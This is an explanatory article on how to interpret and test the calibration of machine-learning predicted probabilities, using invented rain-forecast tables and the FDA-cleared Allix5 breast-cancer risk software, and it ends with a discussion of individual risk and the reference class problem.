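# Interpreting predicted probabilities from machine-learning models: what they do and do not justify

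## What is a predicted probability, and what does "calibrated" mean?

A predicted probability is a number between 0 and 1 that a machine-learning model assigns to a stated event, based on its inputs. Weather services publish such numbers for rain, banks compute them for loan defaults, and doctors get them from software that analyzes scans. Developers fit the model to past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Whether anyone can rely on the number depends first on exactly which event it refers to.

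In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company Clairity to market Allix5, software that analyses a screening mammogram and returns a percentage. Suppose it returns 3% for one woman. The predicted event, as the FDA (2025) defines it in its order, is that she will "receive a diagnosis of breast cancer or develop breast cancer" within five years of the mammogram. The software uses the four standard X-ray views and does not use family history or genetic tests. It learned from data on women screened at 22 clinical sites, and the FDA restricts its use to women with no known breast cancer when they come for screening.

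If any of these parts changes, 3% means something else. The FDA's summary of the evidence, available in full in Innolitics' *Allix5*, defines the output as a "population-based risk estimate", the expected share of women with similar mammogram features who will get the disease within five years. So 3% means that about 3 in every 100 women whose images resemble hers are expected to get it in that time. The estimate leaves out the chance that she dies of something else first.

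### From a raw score to a number between 0 and 1

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Its calculation typically ends in a raw score z, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, the logistic function squeezes that score into the right range:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −3.5 becomes 0.03. With more than two categories, the model gives each category a score, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a photograph has scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", softmax turns them into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which add up to 1.

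Doubling the three scores keeps their order, so "cat" still ranks first, but the outputs become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Both sets of outputs look like probabilities, but at most one can match how often such photographs show cats. Neither function's formula includes a frequency. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?*, from Google's PAIR research group, makes the same point by squaring every score of a rain classifier. This changes the scores, but if the cut-off between "rain" and "no rain" is squared too, every yes-or-no answer stays the same.

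Training pushes a model's outputs towards real frequencies but doesn't guarantee that they match. The usual training penalty is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what actually happened. In expectation, this penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, but training data are finite. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower the penalty by moving its probabilities closer to 1. In the paper's tests on images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network gave its answers probabilities well above the share it got right. A much older 5-layer design was less accurate overall but had no such gap.

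Newer image models tend instead to give their answers probabilities that are too low. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a recent network, classified 86.2% of the images in a standard test correctly, but its probabilities were generally too low. The average gap between probability and accuracy (the expected calibration error) was 9.4 percentage points. An earlier model, the Vision Transformer, classified only 81.8% correctly but had a gap of 3.8 points. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's probabilities are sound.

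### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives probability v, the event happens in a fraction v of them. In symbols, let X stand for the inputs, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p(X) be the predicted probability. Then, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it, perfect calibration means that

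E[Y | p(X) = v] = v

for every value v that the model outputs. The E stands for an average over the population, and the bar means "among cases where". Because Y is always 0 or 1, its average is simply the share of cases in which the event happened.

Here is an invented record of 1,000 days with forecasts from two rain models. Each model uses only four different values, and both happen to group the days in the same way.

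| Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| **1,000** | **240** | **0.24** | **0.24 on average** | **0.24 on average** |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these days. Model B is miscalibrated because its forecasts are too extreme at both ends. It rained on 80 of the 100 days for which the model gave 0.96, and on 20 of the 400 for which it gave 0.01. These errors cancel in the bottom row, so comparing only the overall averages would not reveal them.

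A reliability diagram plots such a table, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis, observed frequency on the vertical axis, and one point for each row. Model A's four points lie exactly on the diagonal. Model B's two lower points, at (0.01, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.20), lie above the diagonal because rain came more often than forecast. Its two upper points, at (0.55, 0.40) and (0.96, 0.80), lie below it. A histogram underneath usually shows how many cases each point represents, here 400, 300, 200 and 100.

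Most models give nearly every case a different value, so analysts have to sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot one point per bin. The choice of bins can change the plot considerably. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different plots.

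Clairity tested the Allix5 software on 77,511 mammography exams from five sites that had supplied no training data, and sorted the exams into ten equal groups by predicted risk. In the lowest group, the average prediction was 0.91% and the estimated cancer rate was 0.67%. In the highest, they were 9.05% and 9.19%. Both points are close to the diagonal. The company then repeated the analysis without 439 exams of women who already had cancer, defined as cancer confirmed by biopsy within 90 days of a suspicious reading. In the highest group, the average prediction was now 8.65%, but the observed rate was only 5.73%.

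Both analyses used the same software, but the E in the definition averaged over a different set of women in each. In the first, cancers already present on the day of the scan raised the observed rate among the highest scores. The second analysis is the relevant one for a woman who does not have cancer now and wants to know her risk over the next five years. In that analysis, a score of about 9% corresponded to an observed frequency closer to 6%. The Innolitics page therefore includes a caution for users that scores above 5%, and particularly above 10%, may substantially overestimate risk. Any claim that a model is calibrated should specify the event and the population.

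### Discrimination and the base rate

Models A and B differ in calibration but rank the 1,000 days in the same order, so they have the same discrimination. Discrimination is how well a model gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

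The table's 240 rainy days and 760 dry days form 182,400 pairs of one rainy and one dry day. Under both models, the rainy day has the higher forecast in 131,600 of these pairs, and the forecasts tie in 33,200. Counting each tie as half gives 148,200 out of 182,400, an AUROC of 0.81. The calculation uses only the order of the forecasts, so even a perfect AUROC would not show that the probabilities are calibrated.

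Predicting breast cancer years ahead is harder than that. Allix5 reached 0.70 on all the test exams and 0.66 when existing cancers were excluded. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms in a Diverse Population* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) tested a different model on 206,929 women in British Columbia. Age alone gave an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The current mammogram gave 0.71, and adding up to four years of earlier mammograms raised it to 0.78.

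The base rate, or prevalence, is the fraction of a population in which the event happens. In the table it is 24%. In the Allix5 test, a biopsy confirmed cancer within five years after 1,723 of the 77,511 exams, or 2.2%. That count doesn't account for women whose follow-up ended early, and the estimates that do average about 3.2% across the ten groups. In a British comparison of four risk algorithms, *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems in the UK screening programme* (2026), there were 1,225 cancers after 112,621 mammograms, or 1.1%. Part of the difference arises because the British set contained only mammograms that had been negative at screening, whereas the American Allix5 set included women who already had cancer.

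Now imagine a third rain model that ignores its inputs and forecasts 0.24 every day. It rained on 240 of the 1,000 days, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. But its forecasts don't separate rainy days from dry ones. Every pair of days is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

This constant predictor is still useful for estimating totals. Someone who needs to know how many rainy days to expect in 1,000 can add up its forecasts and get 240, the same total as from Model A. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an article from a machine-learning conference, argues that the practical value of calibration is that it lets users estimate such averages before any outcomes are known. But the constant predictor can't help anyone choose a day for a wedding, because it gives every day the same forecast.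 If a vendor reports only that a model is calibrated, the model could have the same limitation, which is presumably why the FDA requires makers of breast-cancer risk software to document discrimination as well as calibration.

### The best possible predictor

Between the constant predictor and perfect foresight lies the best that anyone could do with a given set of inputs. Theorists write it as

p*(x) = E[Y | X = x]

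For each possible input x, p*(x) is the share of events among all cases with exactly that input. If the only input were age in whole years, we could estimate p*(x) well by counting, because thousands of women share each age. But if the input is a mammogram, each x appears only once, because no two mammograms match in every pixel. We then see a single outcome for each x, cancer or no cancer, and never the probability itself, so we have no true probabilities to compare with the model's predictions.

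Developers can still move a model towards p* without seeing it. Gopalan and Hu show why with the squared error, the average of (Y − p(X))², which splits into two parts:

E[(Y − p(X))²] = E[(p(X) − p*(X))²] + E[(Y − p*(X))²]

The first part on the right is the model's distance from p*. The second is the error p* itself would have, and it is the same for every model. A lower total therefore means a smaller distance from p*, so squared error is a sound way to compare two models on the same cases. We still don't know how far the better model is from p*, because we can measure only the total from data.

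The best possible prediction, p*, also depends on the inputs, so there is one p* for age and another for a mammogram. Further training cannot recover information that the inputs do not contain. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from people's past diagnoses and a few facts such as smoking and body mass. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which was not among its inputs.

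Calibration is a much weaker condition than equality with p*. For one of the wettest days in the table, Model A gives 0.80 and the constant predictor gives 0.24, yet both are calibrated. This is possible because 0.80 is an average over the 100 days that received that prediction from Model A, while 0.24 is an average over all 1,000 days.

Gopalan and Hu use a thought experiment to show what a calibrated model achieves. Suppose we keep the model's forecasts but replace each day's real weather with the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "rain" with the forecast probability. If the model is perfectly calibrated, someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell the coin tosses from the real record, and so cannot distinguish the model from p*. Someone who also sees the inputs, such as the month, might notice the difference immediately.

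### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

Much of the research on neural networks instead concerns a classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer being correct. For the photograph with outputs of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the answer is "cat" and the confidence is 0.665. Guo and colleagues call confidence calibrated when 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise for other values. This kind of calibration concerns whether the classifier's answer is right, whatever that answer is, rather than whether the photograph shows a cat.

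With a yes-or-no question, the predicted risk is easy to confuse with the confidence in the answer. If a model predicts a 3% risk of cancer and has to answer yes or no, it answers "no cancer" with 97% confidence. In a population where 3% of women have cancer, anyone can answer "no" for every woman with the same confidence and be right 97% of the time without looking at the images.

A model's confidence in its answers can be calibrated even when its event probabilities are not. Suppose a model gives a 0.8 risk to 100 patients, of whom 90 fall ill, and a 0.2 risk to another 100, of whom 30 fall ill. If the model answers with the more likely outcome, it predicts "ill" for the first group and "not ill" for the second, both with confidence 0.8. It is right for 90 patients in the first group and 70 in the second, or 80% overall, so its confidence is calibrated even though the risk it gave each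 group was 10 points too low.

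## How is a claim of calibration tested, and how far does the test reach?

Analysts test whether a model is calibrated by comparing its predicted probabilities with the recorded outcomes of cases that were not used to train it. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, and machine-learning papers usually reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Computing the expected calibration error

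Analysts first sort the n cases into bins by predicted probability. For each bin k they count the cases, n_k, and work out the average prediction, p_k, and the fraction of cases with the event, o_k. Then

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |o_k − p_k|

where the sum runs over all bins. Model B, the rain model whose forecasts were too extreme, used only four values in 1,000 days, so each value can have its own bin.

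| Forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of days | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| | | | **ECE** | **0.092** |

Model B's forecasts miss the observed frequencies by 9.2 percentage points on average. Model A's ECE is 0.

Such an average can hide a large error that affects few cases. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tests a model for people with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, a range that included about 92% of the patients. Above that, a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. Even if the predictions for all the remaining patients were 10 points too high, they would add only 0.8 points to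 the ECE. The error may not change anyone's treatment, since these patients count as very high-risk either way, but it matters to a patient who is told their risk is 30%.

### Where ECE goes wrong

The ECE depends on how the analyst bins the forecasts. Suppose Model B's 300 days at 0.10 and its 200 days at 0.55 go into one bin. The average forecast in that bin is 0.28, and it rained on 140 of the 500 days, which is also 0.28. The underestimates and overestimates cancel, and the ECE drops from 0.092 to 0.032. With a single bin for all 1,000 days, the ECE drops to 0.

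Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can make a model's calibration error look smaller than it is, but never larger. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and at least twice that with finer bins.

But finer bins hold fewer cases, so chance alone can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Take a bin of ten cases that all have a true probability of 0.5, and a model that correctly gives each of them 0.5. The bin will often contain three, four, six or seven events instead of five. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of canceling out. The average gap in such a bin is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases in the bin, it is 1.3 points.

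Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values were spread like those of a real image classifier. The usual expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins systematically indicated a large error for this model. In another simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

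ECE can also jump after a negligible change in a model's predictions. Gopalan and Hu imagine two equally common kinds of case, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A model that gives 0.5 to every case is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the model instead gives 0.499 to the cases without the event and 0.501 to the cases with it, the observed frequencies at these two values are 0 and 1. The ECE rises to 0.499, even though the model has improved and now ranks every pair correctly. If the predictions are grouped into equal-width bins, the result depends on the number of bins. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives 0.499, while an odd number puts all the cases in the middle bin and gives 0.

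*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains that no method can estimate expected calibration error (ECE) with guaranteed accuracy, however large the sample, without an assumption about how smoothly the observed frequency changes with the prediction. This assumption is often reasonable, but the data cannot confirm it.

### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians also ask how strict a standard of calibration a model meets. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels, each of which implies all those above it in the table.

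| Level | Requirement | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | How many events to expect in this population |
| Weak | In addition, predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate | That the model does not exaggerate or flatten risks overall |
| Moderate | Among patients with predicted risk v, a fraction v have the event | That about 10 in 100 patients with a prediction of 10% have the event |
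| Strong | The same holds for every combination of the model's inputs | That the prediction is right for patients who share all those inputs |

Analysts check weak calibration with two numbers based on the log-odds of each prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)). The calibration intercept is the amount they would have to add to every log-odds to make the average prediction match the event rate. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. The calibration slope is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. Model B is calibrated in the mean, with an intercept of 0 because its average forecast is right, but its slope of about 0.53 means it is not weakly calibrated.

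Van Calster and colleagues describe a real model for predicting obstructive coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers. Researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had the disease. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme. The model's AUROC of 0.69 could not have shown either fault.

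"Calibrated" usually means moderately calibrated. Testing for moderate calibration requires a full calibration curve, for which Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. For a cancer that biopsy confirms after 2.2% of screening exams, as in the Allix5 test, that means about 9,000 exams. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope when less data is available, and they call strong calibration utopian. Even moderate calibration averages over everyone who receives the same prediction, so a moderately calibrated model can still be wrong about subgroups.

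Many medical papers report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and returns a p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it. The p-value doesn't show the kind or size of the miscalibration, and the test often misses real errors, so a non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence of good calibration.

Another approach does not group the cases. As *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes it, analysts sort the cases from lowest to highest prediction and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction. If the model is calibrated, the expected total is 0 at every point. Model B's total reaches 16 after the 400 days with the lowest forecasts, rises to 46 after 700 days, falls to 16 after 900 and ends at 0, which is the only value a check of mean calibration uses.

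### When only the top answer is calibrated

With more than two classes, researchers often compute ECE from the model's confidence in its chosen answer alone, which can miss errors in the probabilities it gives the other classes. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. If it assigns these probabilities to 1,000 patients and 500 of them have a benign tumor, the top answer is right half the time at a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is 0. But if 250 of the other patients have the aggressive cancer, its true frequency among the 1,000 is 25%, while the system predicted 10%.

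To catch this error, analysts have to test each class separately, as its own yes-or-no question. The choice of test can change which recalibration method performs better. Kumar and colleagues point to work in which one method beat another on the top answer but lost when researchers tested every class.

### The Brier score

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. The Brier score, which is the average squared error (Y − p)², is proper. The absolute error |Y − p| is not proper. When the true chance of rain is 0.24, a forecast of 0.24 has an expected penalty of 0.36, while a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.24, so the rule rewards false certainty. ECE doesn't reward honesty either, because a forecaster who knows exactly which days will be wet can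 still get a perfect ECE by announcing the base rate every day.

If o is the base rate and all cases in a group have the same prediction, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error with the gaps squared. The second is resolution, which is large when the model sorts cases into groups whose event rates differ widely. The last part is the irreducible uncertainty, which no model can change because it depends only on the base rate. Here are the three parts for the rain models, including the constant predictor.

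| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.051 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.182 | 0.142 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Model B has a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant predictor because its resolution exceeds its calibration error. For this reason, *Probability calibration*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns against taking a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration.

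The same thing can happen with real models. In *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, the hierarchical model had a better Brier score than a rival model (0.141 against 0.151) but a worse ECE (0.118 against 0.082). Its calibration slope was also worse, at 2.69 against 1.49, so its predictions were much too moderate. The two models' confidence intervals overlap widely for both the Brier score and ECE, so the test doesn't establish which model is better on either measure.

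Brier scores from populations with different base rates are not comparable. Where 2.2% of people have the event, a model with no skill that predicts a probability of 0.022 for everyone gets 0.0215, a much better score than Model A's 0.131.

### Recalibration

If a test reveals miscalibration, developers can often reduce it without retraining the model. They take labelled cases that the model was not trained on and fit a function that turns its old probabilities into better ones. Cases from the training set won't do, because the model performs unusually well on them, and the fitted function would leave the new probabilities too extreme. Three methods are common:

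- Temperature scaling divides every raw score z by one number, T, before the logistic or softmax function. A T above 1 pulls probabilities away from the extremes, and a T below 1 pushes them towards the extremes.
- Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces z with az + b. It can therefore shift all the predictions up or down as well as stretch or shrink them.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. Wherever a group with a higher prediction has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the method merges the two and gives both their joint frequency.

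The table shows all three applied to Model B, with the same 1,000 days used for fitting.

| Observed frequency | Model B | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| **ECE** | **0.092** | **0.041** | **0.018** | **0** |

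For yes-or-no predictions, temperature scaling cannot move a forecast across 0.5, so the 0.55 stays too high. It also makes the average forecast worse, raising it from 0.24 to 0.28. Platt scaling can move forecasts across 0.5. Isotonic regression reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, which turns Model B into Model A. But its ECE of 0 was measured on the same days used to fit it, so the correction still needs to be tested on new days.

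More flexible methods need more labelled data. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 cases, but it tends to fit noise on small datasets. In 2017, Guo and colleagues saw an extreme form of this with matrix scaling, which fits a separate number for every pair of classes. With 100 classes, they had to fit more than 10,000 numbers on 5,000 images, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer network rose from 16.5% to 25.5%.

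On that network, temperature scaling cut the ECE to 1.3%, against 5.0% for isotonic regression, and it became the standard choice for neural networks. Hekler and colleagues later found that it still helped newer networks, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, but that a form of isotonic regression did better on every network they tested. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, isotonic regression was best for four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class.

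The limit at 0.5 also matters in practice. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) covers models that state high confidence but are right about as often as chance. On one set of questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one such model, Gemma3-1B, from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

For yes-or-no predictions, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of cases, as does Platt scaling when a is positive, so the AUROC stays the same. With several classes, temperature scaling also leaves the model's chosen answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Isotonic regression nearly preserves the ranking but creates ties. In the language-model study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes left only one. Ties make it harder to pick out the least certain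 answers for review.

None of these methods can separate cases that the model scored the same. The constant rain predictor, for example, still gives every day the same probability after recalibration. Recalibration also fits the scores to the population that supplied the labels, and its benefit may not carry over to another population.

### Newer measures

Theorists have looked for replacements for ECE because of its problems. Gopalan and Hu set four requirements for a good measure. A low value should preserve the benefits of calibration, such as letting people base decisions on the predictions. Analysts should be able to estimate the measure from a manageable sample. It should barely change when the predictions change slightly, and it should work for more than two classes. ECE meets only the first requirement.

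One alternative to ECE, the distance to calibration, is the smallest average change in predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the model that predicts 0.499 and 0.501, it is at most 0.001, because moving every prediction to 0.5 would calibrate the model. ECE instead measures the distance to the calibrated model that keeps the same groups and predicts each group's observed frequency. Here those frequencies are 0 and 1, so ECE is about 0.5.

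The distance to calibration depends on the model's inputs, so predictions and outcomes alone do not determine it. Gopalan and Hu show that models with distances of 0.1 and 0.02 can produce identical records of predictions and outcomes.

The smooth calibration error gets around this. It is the largest value of

|E[w(p(X)) × (Y − p(X))]|

over all weight functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the prediction itself. Without the limit on how fast w changes, the formula gives ECE, because w can then switch from −1 to 1 between 0.499 and 0.501 and pick up the full gap at both values. With the limit, w can change by only 0.002 over that interval, and the result is about 0.0005. Analysts can compute this measure efficiently from predictions and outcomes, and it is always within a factor of two of the smallest distance to calibration consistent with them. It meets every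 requirement except the extension to many classes. Its values are not on the same scale as ECE. Model B's smooth calibration error is 0.029, against an ECE of 0.092.

Another measure, calibration decision loss, is the most that anyone could lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of correcting them first, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If it is low, no one making such a decision would lose much by skipping the correction. But like ECE, it jumps after tiny changes and needs large samples. Gopalan and Hu know of no measure that meets all four requirements.

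Other researchers keep ECE as the target and try to estimate it without bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort the cases by prediction, multiply each case's error, Y − p, by that of the next case, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products tend to cancel, so the average is close to 0. If it rains on 40% of the days with forecasts near 0.55, the errors there average −0.15 and the products average about 0.0225, the square of the gap. The expected value of the average never exceeds the version of ECE that squares the gaps.

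Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, test calibration by recalibrating the predictions. They fit a correction on part of the data and measure how much it lowers a suitable penalty on the rest. Their method handles many classes and, on average, does not overstate the calibration error. A result clearly above 0 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a result near 0 may only mean that the fitted correction missed it.

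### What a report of good calibration must state

A claim such as "The model is well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01" means little without details of the test. A usable report defines the event and the period in which it has to happen. It describes the population, including the base rate and any exclusions, which made a large difference in the Allix5 test. It gives the dates on which the cases were collected, because patients and treatments change, and the numbers of cases and events, which determine how small an error the test could have found. It also names the measure, gives the number and type of any bins, and states whether the test covered only the top answer or every class. If the developers recalibrated the model, they should confirm that they tested it on cases not used for the recalibration.

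A report can include all of this and still be short, as in this invented example: "We tested the model on 20,000 women without known breast cancer, screened at three clinics in 2019 and 2020. We had not used their data to train or recalibrate the model. Within five years, 440 of them (2.2%) were diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with an average prediction of 2.3%. The calibration slope was 0.96 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.06). Among the tenth of women with the highest predictions, the average prediction was 8.1%, and 7.6% were diagnosed."

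## Is a predicted risk a fact about the individual it is quoted for?

Even the best calibration report describes groups, such as the tenth of women with the highest predictions. When a doctor tells a woman her predicted risk, though, she will probably take it as a fact about her own body. According to *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer*, a patient with an estimated 11% risk of cardiovascular disease doesn't have an 11% chance of it, because the number describes people with the same risk factors. Which people those are depends on which factors the model's developers chose to include.

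### One person, three calibrated risks

Suppose two yes-or-no features, A and B, divide a population into four groups of equal size, and the event is more common in some groups than in others. One model uses only A, another uses only B, and a third uses both. Each model predicts the event rate among people who have the same values for the features it uses.

| Group | Event rate | Model using A | Model using B | Model using both |
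|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| A only | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| B only | 50% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Maria has A but not B. The model using only A groups her with everyone who has A, so it predicts the average of 30% and 70%, which is 50%. The model using only B groups her with everyone who lacks B, so it predicts the average of 10% and 30%, which is 20%. The model using both features predicts 30%.

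All three models are perfectly calibrated, since each prediction is the event rate among the people who receive it. A reference class is the group of similar cases whose event frequency is used as one case's probability. Maria belongs to many such groups, and their frequencies differ. How to choose among them is what philosophers call the reference class problem.

The 30% prediction uses the most information and comes from the best of the three models, with a Brier score of 0.19, against 0.20 for the model using B and 0.23 for the model using A. That does not make it Maria's real risk, because recording another feature could change it. Suppose someone records a third feature, C, which half the people with only A have. Among people with only A, the event happens to 10% of those with C and 50% of those without it. The average is still 30%, so the earlier prediction remains calibrated, but Maria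 has C, so her prediction drops to 10%. Every further feature can change the number again, and it also makes the group of people who share her recorded features smaller. With enough detail, that group contains only Maria, and the event will either happen to her or not.

### From groups to individuals, and from individuals to groups

In *On Individual Risk* (2018), the statistician Philip Dawid describes two ways of connecting a person's probability with frequencies in groups. The usual way, he writes, starts from the group. To estimate the risk that a man, Sam, will die within 12 months, an analyst picks a few characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking, finds people in the mortality records who match Sam on all of them, and uses their death rate as Sam's risk.

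That death rate is useful, but the analyst can call it Sam's own risk only by assuming either that the people in the group are alike in every relevant respect or that nothing known about Sam sets him apart from them. Neither assumption is realistic if Sam's doctor knows him well.

More data would not remove the ambiguity. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam, and an analyst with unlimited exam records. Karl's risk of failing could be his own failure rate in all his other exams, which ignores how hard the statistics exam is, or the failure rate of all the other students in statistics, which ignores how able Karl is. The two rates will usually differ.

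The other way starts from the individual. A forecaster gives every case a probability, by any method, and then compares the forecasts with what happened. Dawid makes this comparison stricter in stages. Suppose it rains only on odd-numbered days and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated over all days, but they fail a test restricted to odd-numbered days, when it always rains. In the strictest version, the forecasts have to match the observed frequency in every subset of days that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

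This requirement almost determines the forecasts. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the number of cases grows. Group frequencies then determine individual probabilities, and nobody has to choose a reference class.

But the result holds only in the limit, so a forecaster could change the predictions for any finite number of people and still pass. The theorem therefore doesn't fix any single person's risk. No method can guarantee forecasts that will pass whatever happens. Forecasters with different information can also disagree forever, as the model using A and the model using both features do about Maria. Their predictions are still related, because everyone who gets 50% from the model using A gets either 30% or 70% from the fuller model, and these average 50%.

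Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to an information base, meaning the facts the forecast takes into account. "Maria's risk is 30%" is therefore incomplete unless it includes those facts, as in "Maria's risk is 30%, given A and B." Dawid would ideally use the most detailed information available, but predictions from very detailed information are harder to calibrate. For parole decisions, he suggests the law could specify which characteristics to consider.

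One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in the *New York Times* in 2013 about her preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman." The number apparently came from the website of the company Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2. So it was the top of a range for a large group, although it sounds like a measurement of Jolie in particular. It was relevant to her decision, but a model that also used other facts about her might have given a different number.

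### Is there a true probability to find?

Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that there are no true probabilities to uncover. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a limited description of the situation, such as "a woman with this mutation", and a rule that turns the description into a number, such as a table of cancer rates. Changing either the description or the rule can change the number. For example, two mortality tables can give a man different chances of reaching 61 even if everyone agrees to describe him as a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis.

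Höltgen extends this to gambling, where probabilities seem most objective. The usual odds in roulette are based on every number being equally likely. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted outcomes better than those odds and used it successfully in casinos. The usual odds were right for someone who knew only that the wheel was fair, but not for someone with the device.

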